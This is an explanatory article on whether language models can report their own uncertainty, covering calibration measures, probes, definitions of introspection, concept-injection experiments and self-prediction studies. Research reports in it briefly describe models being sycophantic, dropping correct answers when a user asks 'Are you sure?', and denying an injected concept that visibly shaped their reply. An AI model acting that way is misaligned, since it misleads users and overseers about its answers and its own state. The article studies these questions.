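# Can language models report their own internal uncertainty?

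## What are a model's internal signals of uncertainty, and how can it report them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one fragment at a time, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers have two ways to guess which kind they are looking at. They can measure something in the network's internal state, or in the probabilities it computes, that helps predict whether an answer is right. This is an internal uncertainty signal. Or they can ask the model how sure it is and take down what it writes, which is its verbal confidence. The two often part company. The central question is whether the written number comes from the internal signal or from somewhere else, such as the way people in the training text talk about being sure. (Whether a report of this kind deserves the name "introspection" is a dispute of its own.)

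### From text to probabilities

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors at each layer and token are the model's activations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. Information computed by an early layer, including any that bears on whether the answer will be right, can stay in this sum for later layers to use and for researchers to read.

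After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a question offers four options, A to D, and the four letters score 2.4, 1.6, 1.1 and 0. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The model can then take the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Suppose it answers A and, when asked how sure it is, writes "90%".

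### Four places to take a reading

The simplest measure of the model's confidence is the probability it gives its answer, here 0.55. This is called log-probability confidence, because software usually returns the logarithms of the probabilities, and it requires no computation beyond producing the answer. However, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that these probabilities apply to wordings rather than claims. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a small probability even when the model strongly favours the claim. Labelling the options with letters avoids this problem, but then the 0.55 only measures A's probability relative to B, C and D. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration,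 and that even the largest model tested chose the new option too rarely.

A single option's probability also leaves out how the rest is spread over the other options. Output consistency uses the whole distribution. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) defines it as 1 − H / log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, the sum of −p log p over the options. Entropy is highest, at log M, when every option is equally likely, so consistency runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when one option has all the probability. For the worked question, the four entropy terms are 0.329, 0.347, 0.285 and 0.150, which add up to 1.11. Dividing by log 4, or 1.386, gives 0.80, so the consistency is 0.20. This measures how peaked the distribution is, not the chance of being right, and it would be the same whichever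 option were correct.

When the answer is a paragraph or a program, there are no probabilities for four answer letters to read. Researchers instead ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the sampled answers agree. On the worked multiple-choice question, twenty samples would give, on average, eleven As, five Bs, three Cs and one D, which only recovers what the letter probabilities already show and takes twenty times the computation. For free text, sampling is often the practical choice, though researchers have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

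Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that was correct to measure whether the model knew the answer. A model can score well on this measure without knowing the answer, a problem they credit Owain Evans with pointing out. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random.

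A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes the model's activations as input. To train one, researchers take questions with known answers, record an activation vector h for each, and fit a weight vector v so that v·h separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A sigmoid function then maps v·h to a number between 0 and 1. If v·h were 0.4 on the worked question, the probe would output 0.60. The four option probabilities don't determine that number, and another probe might output 0.3 or 0.8 on the same question. Researchers hope that the activations contain information about correctness that the final probabilities have lost.

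Kadavath and colleagues and Yax and colleagues both adjusted the network while training the probe, so their probes may partly detect a signal that this training created. Whether training creates such a signal or only teaches a model to report it is a separate question. Even when the network is left unchanged, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, a problem Van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap.

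Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal signal by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour shifts as predicted. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, built such a direction for Google's Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, so that the contrast would reflect confidence and not accuracy. They averaged the residual stream over each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to 3% of the stream's usual size. They then multiplied the result by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and added it to the stream while the model worked on other questions. A shift in behaviour would show that the direction affects it, but the direction might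 also carry information other than confidence.

A model can also state its confidence in words. Kumaran and colleagues asked for this in a separate pass, giving the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer. The model picked one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. The model produces this report by predicting tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces a stated "90%" to match the probability it gave its answer, which might be 0.55. Another method asks the question in words but measures the response as a probability. The researcher gives the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True), and Lin and colleagues call it the indirect logit.

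Suppose that on another four-option question, the model puts a probability of 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others. It says it is 97% sure of its answer, but the answer is wrong.

| Reading | Answer A at 0.55 | Wrong answer at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Output consistency | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Twenty sampled answers | about 11 agree | 19 or 20 agree, as a rule |
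| Probe on activations | 0.60, if v·h is 0.4 | not fixed by the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 97% |

On the 0.55 question, the stated 90% is far from the other readings, though A may well be correct. On the 0.97 question, the report matches the answer's probability to the percentage point, but the answer is false. Whether a report is faithful to the internal signal is therefore a separate question from whether it misleads about the answer, and an experiment that checks only one gives little evidence about the other.

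Yax and colleagues doubt that anything inside the model could reveal the 0.97 error. They argue that training text contains falsehoods and that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case both can leave the same internal trace. They haven't proved this, and a probe that reliably picked out confident errors on unfamiliar subjects would be evidence against it.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

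Judging a signal takes many questions and two different tests. One is whether the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Kumaran and colleagues measured 0.90 for the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option factual questions, so a right answer outranked a wrong one about nine times in ten. If A is correct, the two worked questions are an example of the other tenth, where the wrong answer gets the higher reading.

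Confidence scores can also be tested for calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers at 90% confidence, nine in ten are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single "90%" on one question is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. If the model wrote "90%" on a hundred questions like the one in the first worked example and got 55 of them right, the gap in that bin would be 0.35.

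A signal can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers half of a hundred questions correctly, and a signal is 0.95 for every right answer and 0.90 for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but its ECE, with one bin for each value, is the average of 0.05 and 0.90, or 0.475, which is very poor. A signal that was always 0.50 would have an ECE of zero on the same questions but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

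Kadavath and colleagues trained a readout on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, where it ranked questions well (AUROC 0.928) but had a Brier score of 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. Most of the original readout's error on arithmetic was therefore in the scale of its confidence values rather than their order.

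Scale is easier to fix than ranking. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant before softmax turns them into probabilities, with the constant chosen to minimize the ECE on held-out questions. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues found a constant of 4.1, so the raw probabilities had been far too extreme, and scaling brought the ECE to 0.046. In the worked example, the same constant would turn 0.55 into 0.32 and 0.97 into 0.50, so the wrong answer would still have the higher probability. Kumaran and colleagues treat the ranking, and so the AUROC, as unchanged by this step. That is exactly true with two options. With four, rescaling can swap the order of some pairs, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the losing options, but it can't be relied on to fix a signal that ranks badly.

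### How the question opened

Classifier calibration was already an established subject in 2022, when two papers extended it to what a language model can report about itself.

In May 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence after each arithmetic answer. They used about 10,000 training examples covering addition, subtraction and closely related operations, and labeled each with the share of that type of problem that GPT-3 got right. They then tested the model on types of problem it had not been trained on. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the written confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for the answer probabilities of GPT-3 without fine-tuning. On multiplication and division, the answer probabilities had the lower error, 10.4 against 15.5. A linear probe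 on embeddings from a related GPT-3 model partly separated right answers from wrong ones, which they took as tentative evidence that the model had features related to uncertainty before it was trained to express it.

They also noted that a model might be calibrated only because it imitates a calibrated speaker. The labels raise a similar worry because they record how often GPT-3 succeeds at a kind of problem, which anyone with its scores could learn without looking inside the model.

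Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed in July with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% regardless of the answer. A few worked examples improved its calibration, and for short answers it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled attempts before asking about one of them. They also studied P(IK), for "I know", the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. They considered having the model state this confidence in words, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they settled on a value head, a small extra output trained together with the rest of the network. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on story completion, where its estimates were uniformly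 too low. So the best-known early evidence that models "mostly know what they know" came from token probabilities and a trained value head, not from models saying how sure they were.

### Signal, report, decision

A model's uncertainty is useful only if a signal in its activations or probabilities separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones, the model's report carries that signal, and the model makes a decision that fits it, whether to answer, abstain (decline to answer), or pass the question on. Kumaran and colleagues treat that decision as a comparison between confidence and a threshold. Suppose a user tells the model to abstain whenever it is less than 70% sure. On the first worked question, 0.55 is below the threshold and the stated 90% is above it, so whether the model answers depends on which of the two the decision uses, if it uses either.

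## What would show that a report draws on the model's own internal state?

A model's confidence report can be accurate without drawing on any uncertainty signal inside the network. Suppose a model answers a trivia question about a minor medieval battle, reports 60% confidence, and is right about 60% of the time on questions like it. Minor battles are hard for nearly everyone, so a model trained on large amounts of human writing could arrive at 60% from the wording of the question alone. A well-read person, or a second model given only the question, could do the same.

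Training a model to report accurately doesn't show that its reports draw on its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to report simple signals in their own activations. Ordinary fine-tuning produced what the paper calls causal bypass, meaning that the reports did not depend on the signals they were meant to describe. Checking only accuracy could have missed this problem, which the researchers reduced by intervening on the network during training.

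Showing that a report draws on the model's internal state requires evidence about where the report comes from. Four proposed definitions of introspection in language models set different criteria for this, so the same report can satisfy one and fail another.

### What each definition demands

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the most permissive criterion in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They did not count this description as introspective because they attributed it to imitation of how human writers describe their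 work.

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report about its sampling temperature as drawing on its internal state. Sampling temperature divides the logits, as temperature scaling does, but it is applied while the model is drawing tokens. A high value spreads the probability over more tokens and makes the text more erratic. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote a plain fact about the largest land animals and concluded LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan consider the causal link sufficient because the temperature affected the sentence and the model based its judgment on the sentence. They accept that the model was reading its own text, because on some philosophical accounts people know their own minds in much the same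 way, by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model M1 reports a fact about itself by introspection if the report is correct and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, since the fact is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" also fails if M1's training data contained enough negative feedback on multiplication for M2 to make the same prediction. Otherwise, the report might be introspective. The definition doesn't specify how M1 gets the fact. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the model internally computes what it would answer and then reports some property of that answer. Their experiments had models make this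 kind of prediction about their own behaviour.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process may make mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than the third party's would. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person correctly says they have a fever. This report would qualify as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because the person's temperature helped cause it, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. The distinction matters in practice because asking the model gains nothing if an outside evaluator would do as well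 with the same computation.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but ungrounded. Third, the state's influence on the report must be internal, meaning that it doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Fourth, the report must derive from a metacognitive representation, which is an internal representation of the fact that the model is in that state. A model could fail this last condition if its activations push it towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about" and the push supplies "love". The sentence is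 true, but the model had no internal representation that it was thinking about love before it produced the word.

### One report of 60%, three ways of getting there

A model's stated confidence can match its internal state as well as its track record, as when it reports "60%" for an answer to which it assigns a probability of 0.60. It could have produced that number by estimating how hard the question looks, by sampling ten answers and finding that six agree, or by reading its own answer probability within a single pass through the network.

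| Definition | Judges the question's difficulty | Samples ten answers and counts | Reads its answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Fails: no link from the 0.60 to the report | Passes | Passes |
| Binder and colleagues | Fails if M2 judges difficulty as well | Passes unless M2 also says 60% | Passes unless M2 also says 60% |
| Song and colleagues | Fails | Fails: anyone can sample and count | Depends on what the outsider can see |
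| Lindsey | Fails: not grounded | Fails: not internal | Meets three conditions, the fourth is open |

When the model judges difficulty, the question's obscurity causes both the 0.60 and the report, so the two agree although neither depends on the other. The definitions of introspection disagree most about sampling. Comșa and Shanahan mention sampling as a way a model could assess its uncertainty behind the scenes, and they would accept the result as introspection. Song and colleagues would not, because an outsider can ask the model the question ten times using the same amount of computation.

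A model that does read its own probability can still fail two of the tests. Binder and colleagues' test compares what M1 and M2 report, not how they arrive at it. If M2 has learned from M1's record that M1 is usually about 60% sure about medieval battles, it reports the same number, and M1 gets no credit for having read its own probability. The result of Song and colleagues' test depends largely on who the third party is. Someone running the model can read 0.60 off the output layer without extra computation, so the report has no advantage over that person. A user who sees only text would have to sample many times for a rough estimate, so the report might well have an advantage over that user. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) specifies an outsider who knows only the model's input and output texts. It defines a quantity as privileged if the model can reliably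 recover it, because its internal states encode it, and that outsider can't.

It is unclear whether such a report meets Lindsey's fourth condition, because the network might convert a probability into a number-word by a fixed association, as it converted the push towards "love" into a word. The report would then be grounded, useful and perhaps well calibrated, even though the network had no internal representation that its answer was uncertain.

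Researchers cannot separate the three routes with a single question. They need either a set of questions whose apparent difficulty doesn't match the model's own probability, or an experiment that changes one of these while holding the other fixed.

### The temperature experiment

Song and colleagues extended Comșa and Shanahan's temperature case by varying the style of the sentence separately from the temperature. They asked models for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no style specified, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Each model then wrote a short paragraph reflecting on its temperature, ending with HIGH or LOW. The older Gemini models were no longer available, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every prompt three times at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

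All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a "factual" one. The subject mattered less, though three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The answers followed the style the prompt had asked for, so a user could flip them by changing one adjective.

A second study compared models' judgments of their own temperature with judgments by other models. Song and colleagues kept only sentences that models had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. In self-reflection, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same response. In within-model prediction, the same model received the sentence and a description of the prompt, attributed to an unnamed language model, and judged the temperature. Across-model prediction used the same setup with a different model as the judge. If a model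 had any private information about its temperature, self-reflection should have been more accurate than across-model prediction.

It didn't, and within-model prediction had no advantage over across-model prediction either. But accuracy was no better than random guessing in any condition, so the missing self-advantage doesn't show much about what a model knows. The experiment does show that the causal link from state to report can be too weak, and too easy to override with a prompt, for the report to be useful.

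Temperature is also an odd stand-in for confidence. It is applied to the logits after the network has computed them, so the activations that produce the first token don't encode its value. The network does compute the spread of probability over possible answers. A null result for temperature is therefore little evidence about whether models can report their confidence.

### Changing the state and watching the report

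The direct way to test whether a report draws on an internal state is to alter that state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this by concept injection, a use of steering. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the vector to the residual stream while the model was responding, and on others he did nothing. The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether a concept had been injected. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly.

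Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. To check whether injection made models more likely to say yes, or less confident in saying no, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. In some failed trials, the injected concept clearly influenced the model's answer even though the model denied detecting an injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported detecting nothing and added that the ocean was calm.

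Another of his experiments comes closer to testing uncertainty. He forced a model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. They accepted the word as their own more often when he had injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced word. Injecting it afterward had no similar effect. The model must therefore be comparing a word in its output with what it had been about to produce. This comparison gives some estimate of how likely the word was, and it draws on earlier activations. But noticing an unlikely word is very different from estimating the probability that a factual answer is correct.

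Concept injection shows that a model's report can depend on its activations while the text stays fixed, which supports only a narrow conclusion about uncertainty. The experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" in a way that never occurred in training, whereas doubt about a battle's date would arise as the model answers, and it comes in degrees. Lindsey also describes a circuit that detects whether an entity is familiar and seems to work separately from the circuits that retrieve facts about it. If a model reports 60% confidence because a name is unfamiliar, the number comes from inside the network but may carry no information about the particular answer it gave.

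Researchers disagree about how much information the detection signal contains. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) finds that models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what it was. It attributes correct identifications to ordinary steering, which makes a model talk about the injected concept anyway. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found that its later reports carried some information about which one. With a prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the reports carried 1.05 of the roughly 3.2 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly. The disagreement matters for confidence reports because a signal that only registers something unusual could make a model hedge,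 but couldn't determine whether it should say 60% or 80%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the model usually denied any injection in its sampled text, even though its residual stream contained a clear detection signal that faded in the last layers. The same prompt raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. So a model's failure to report a state is weak evidence that it has no access to that state.

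### What carries the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect a concept injected into their activations. It traced detection to two stages. Features soon after the injection layer respond to many kinds of disturbance, and they suppress later "gate" features, which by default make the model answer "No". Naming the concept relies on largely separate, later layers.

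Macar and colleagues also tested whether the model detected concepts only because their vectors lay along a "yes" direction. If one direction explained every detection, adding the difference between two concepts' vectors and adding the opposite of that difference could not both trigger a detection. Both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. Still, the direction separating detected from undetected concepts may be relevant to uncertainty. It promoted words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and demoted "confused" and "ambiguous", and they interpreted it as something like confidence.

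The ability to detect an injection came from training after the initial text-prediction stage. Before that training, the base model claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In a model family with public checkpoints, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter task, with ten labelled tokens in the prompt. The researchers either injected a concept vector at one of the ten or did nothing, and the model had to give the label of the injected token or say "none". They scored only the first output token, so the model had no text of its own to reason from. Averaged over several labelling schemes, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 54%, 44% and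 66% of injected trials, against 10% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the concepts that each model located best in calibration runs. False alarm rates also varied. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly said "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers controlled whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads mostly determined which one. They combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The reported position matched the later heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' injection in 3% to 5%.

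### When the input alone is enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that much of the evidence for introspection fails before any question about mechanism arises. One line of research tests whether a model can access its own activations by computing labels from them, showing the model sentences with their labels, and asking it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the input words before any layer has processed them in context. On labels from an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, these classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B's own predictions.

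They found the same in a second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it, using three strength classes. Gemma 3 27B predicted the correct class 48% of the time for the true fact and 42% of the time for the contradicting claim. A classifier did better, at 57% and 50%, though it saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no indication that the prompt contained a conflict.

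If a classifier given only the input does as well as the model, the model needn't have used its activations, but it might still have used them. Singh and colleagues therefore also removed the clue in the input. They shuffled the labels before computing the internal direction, so that the direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always giving the most common label. This doesn't show that models can't read their own uncertainty about an answer, because that uncertainty has obvious uses, while a model has no reason to be able to read an arbitrary direction in activation space.

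Aoki and colleagues found a similar problem with a claim that models can control their activations. In the earlier experiment, a model could raise its score by writing the kind of sentence the score rewarded. So Aoki's team made models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn, computed from their activations. The models had to raise the score without being told what it measured. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets, although the probes used to compute the scores were only 73.1% accurate on average.

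Concept injection avoids the objection that a model could produce its report from the input alone, because the prompt is the same with and without the injected vector. Singh and colleagues accept this, but point out that a two-way test, with only these two kinds of trial, can't distinguish a model that detects a change to its activations from one that detects only that something is odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which nobody touched the activations but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection on these trials. When they could also choose "manipulation of the prompt", Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported nothing. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-way test can't establish introspection,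 but not that the models lack it.

Zou and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that detecting an anomaly is compatible with introspecting. If the anomaly is in the network's own state, and the report depends on it without going through written text or translating it directly into a word, then detecting the anomaly is a way of accessing that state. Their task also keeps the text the same and asks for a location, which a general tendency to say "yes" can't supply. In a control, they put the concept words in the prompt instead of injecting the concepts, and the models did not reliably point to the words.

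This answers the objection that the models only read their input or lean towards "yes". It doesn't address the result with obsessive prompts, which suggests that in larger models the detection mechanism also responds to disturbances that come from the text. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process, one that represents the network's own states as such. They say a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would fall short of this, even though it would be reliable and would depend directly on the state.

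A similar rule that turned the spread of answer probabilities into a percentage would fall short in the same way, but that would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to trust a stated 60%. They would need the number to change when the model's own uncertainty changes, and to predict errors better than a reader of the question could. Neither concept injection nor the temperature experiment tests either of these for confidence.

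## Do models predict their own behaviour better than other models can?

If a model has information about itself that other models lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than they can. Researchers can check these predictions by running the model, which makes them easier to test than most claims about inner states. When a model reports its confidence, it is also making a prediction, but whether its answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model.

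### Forecasting an answer without giving it

Binder and colleagues asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". To find the true answer, they gave the same model the prompt alone, in a separate context at temperature 0. If it responded "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the prompt. They also barred the model from writing out any reasoning, since it could otherwise write the completion first and then inspect it.

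Other questions asked whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, answer either B or D to a multiple-choice question, or pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. Models were trained on six datasets and tested on six others that covered the same properties, so the test measured transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of question. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its answers on Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, then be tested on the same question with lists of animals.

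The baseline always predicted the most common response for that type of question, regardless of the prompt. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" scores 80%. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Binder's team then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question about the model's response with the correct answer, taken from its actual response. GPT-4o's average accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The average mixes yes-or-no questions with questions that have dozens of possible answers, so 50% isn't chance here. The trained GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its output.

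That rise proves little by itself, since almost any forecaster could learn something about GPT-4o from 30,000 facts about it. The researchers therefore gave the same kind of facts to a second model, a test that set the pattern for later work. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour with the same number and mix of examples. GPT-4o's examples came from the fine-tuned Llama because fine-tuning had slightly shifted Llama's answers. If anything, this choice helped GPT-4o. They then repeated the test with the two models' roles swapped.

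| Forecaster | Accuracy in forecasting Llama 70B | Accuracy in forecasting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted its own behaviour about 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. General ability can't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o also beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

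Two further tests checked whether the forecasts contained information missing from the training examples. One concerned the spread of a model's answers. The examples recorded only the single answer a model gives at temperature 0, not how likely the alternatives were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecaster of the second character would say "a" 70% of the time. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts 20 times each and compared the forecasts with the behaviour. For the second character of animal names, the average gap between the two was 23.0 for untrained models, 8.7 after training on a model's own behaviour, and 21.3 after training on another model's. For Llama, the effect was weaker on other properties.

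In the other test, the researchers checked whether the forecasts would follow a change in the model's behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to forecast itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier self, its forecasts would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

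### Where the advantage runs out

When the output was long, the trained models couldn't beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. This fits self-simulation, the mechanism that Binder and colleagues suspect. A network can plausibly work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and the word's second letter, "u", in its later ones, but it has no room to work out a whole film review this way.

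Self-knowledge also didn't help predict sycophancy, here meaning that a model drops its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o trained on records of Llama's behaviour reached 76.5%. The training didn't carry over to other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of the same model, except for a token-prediction test that resembled the training questions. The researchers concede that the skill they did find has no practical use, since anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a sentence can ask it to do so.

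*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar result using true-or-false claims about how models behave, checked by counterfactual experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about themselves and about each other. Training greatly improved performance on new prompts, but each model learned to judge claims about the other just as well as the other judged claims about itself. The researchers describe earlier results on hints as mixed, because Li and colleagues (2026) did find that models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in that setting.

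### A model is most like itself

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can without introspecting. Llama and GPT-4o were trained on different data and tend to respond differently. Given a new prompt, GPT-4o might favour "Everest" where Llama favours "Fuji", and a few thousand examples of Llama's behaviour won't teach GPT-4o Llama's tendencies on every subject. Llama already has those tendencies, but so would any model that responds similarly. If such a model predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama does, similarity would explain Llama's success.

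Song, Mahowald and Hu, who also ran the temperature experiment with Harvey Lederman, designed the experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) around this objection. Without any fine-tuning, they tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a very similar model could. They used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

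They chose grammar because a model's own view of a sentence is directly measurable there. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. The model assigns a probability to each sentence as a string of text, and the difference in log probability is its direct preference:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the model finds the first sentence twenty times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is about 3.0. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies, and took the difference between the log probabilities of those replies. ΔMeta is this difference averaged over both orders of presentation, which cancels any preference for one position. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated how well A's judgements (ΔMeta) tracked B's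 string probabilities (ΔDirect) across the sentence pairs. If A has access to its own probabilities, its judgements should track them better than they track B's, even when B is very similar to A.

They began with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't show whether a model has self-knowledge. The models understood the task, and all scored above chance by both methods. But judgements and probabilities agreed only weakly, and even within a single model the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

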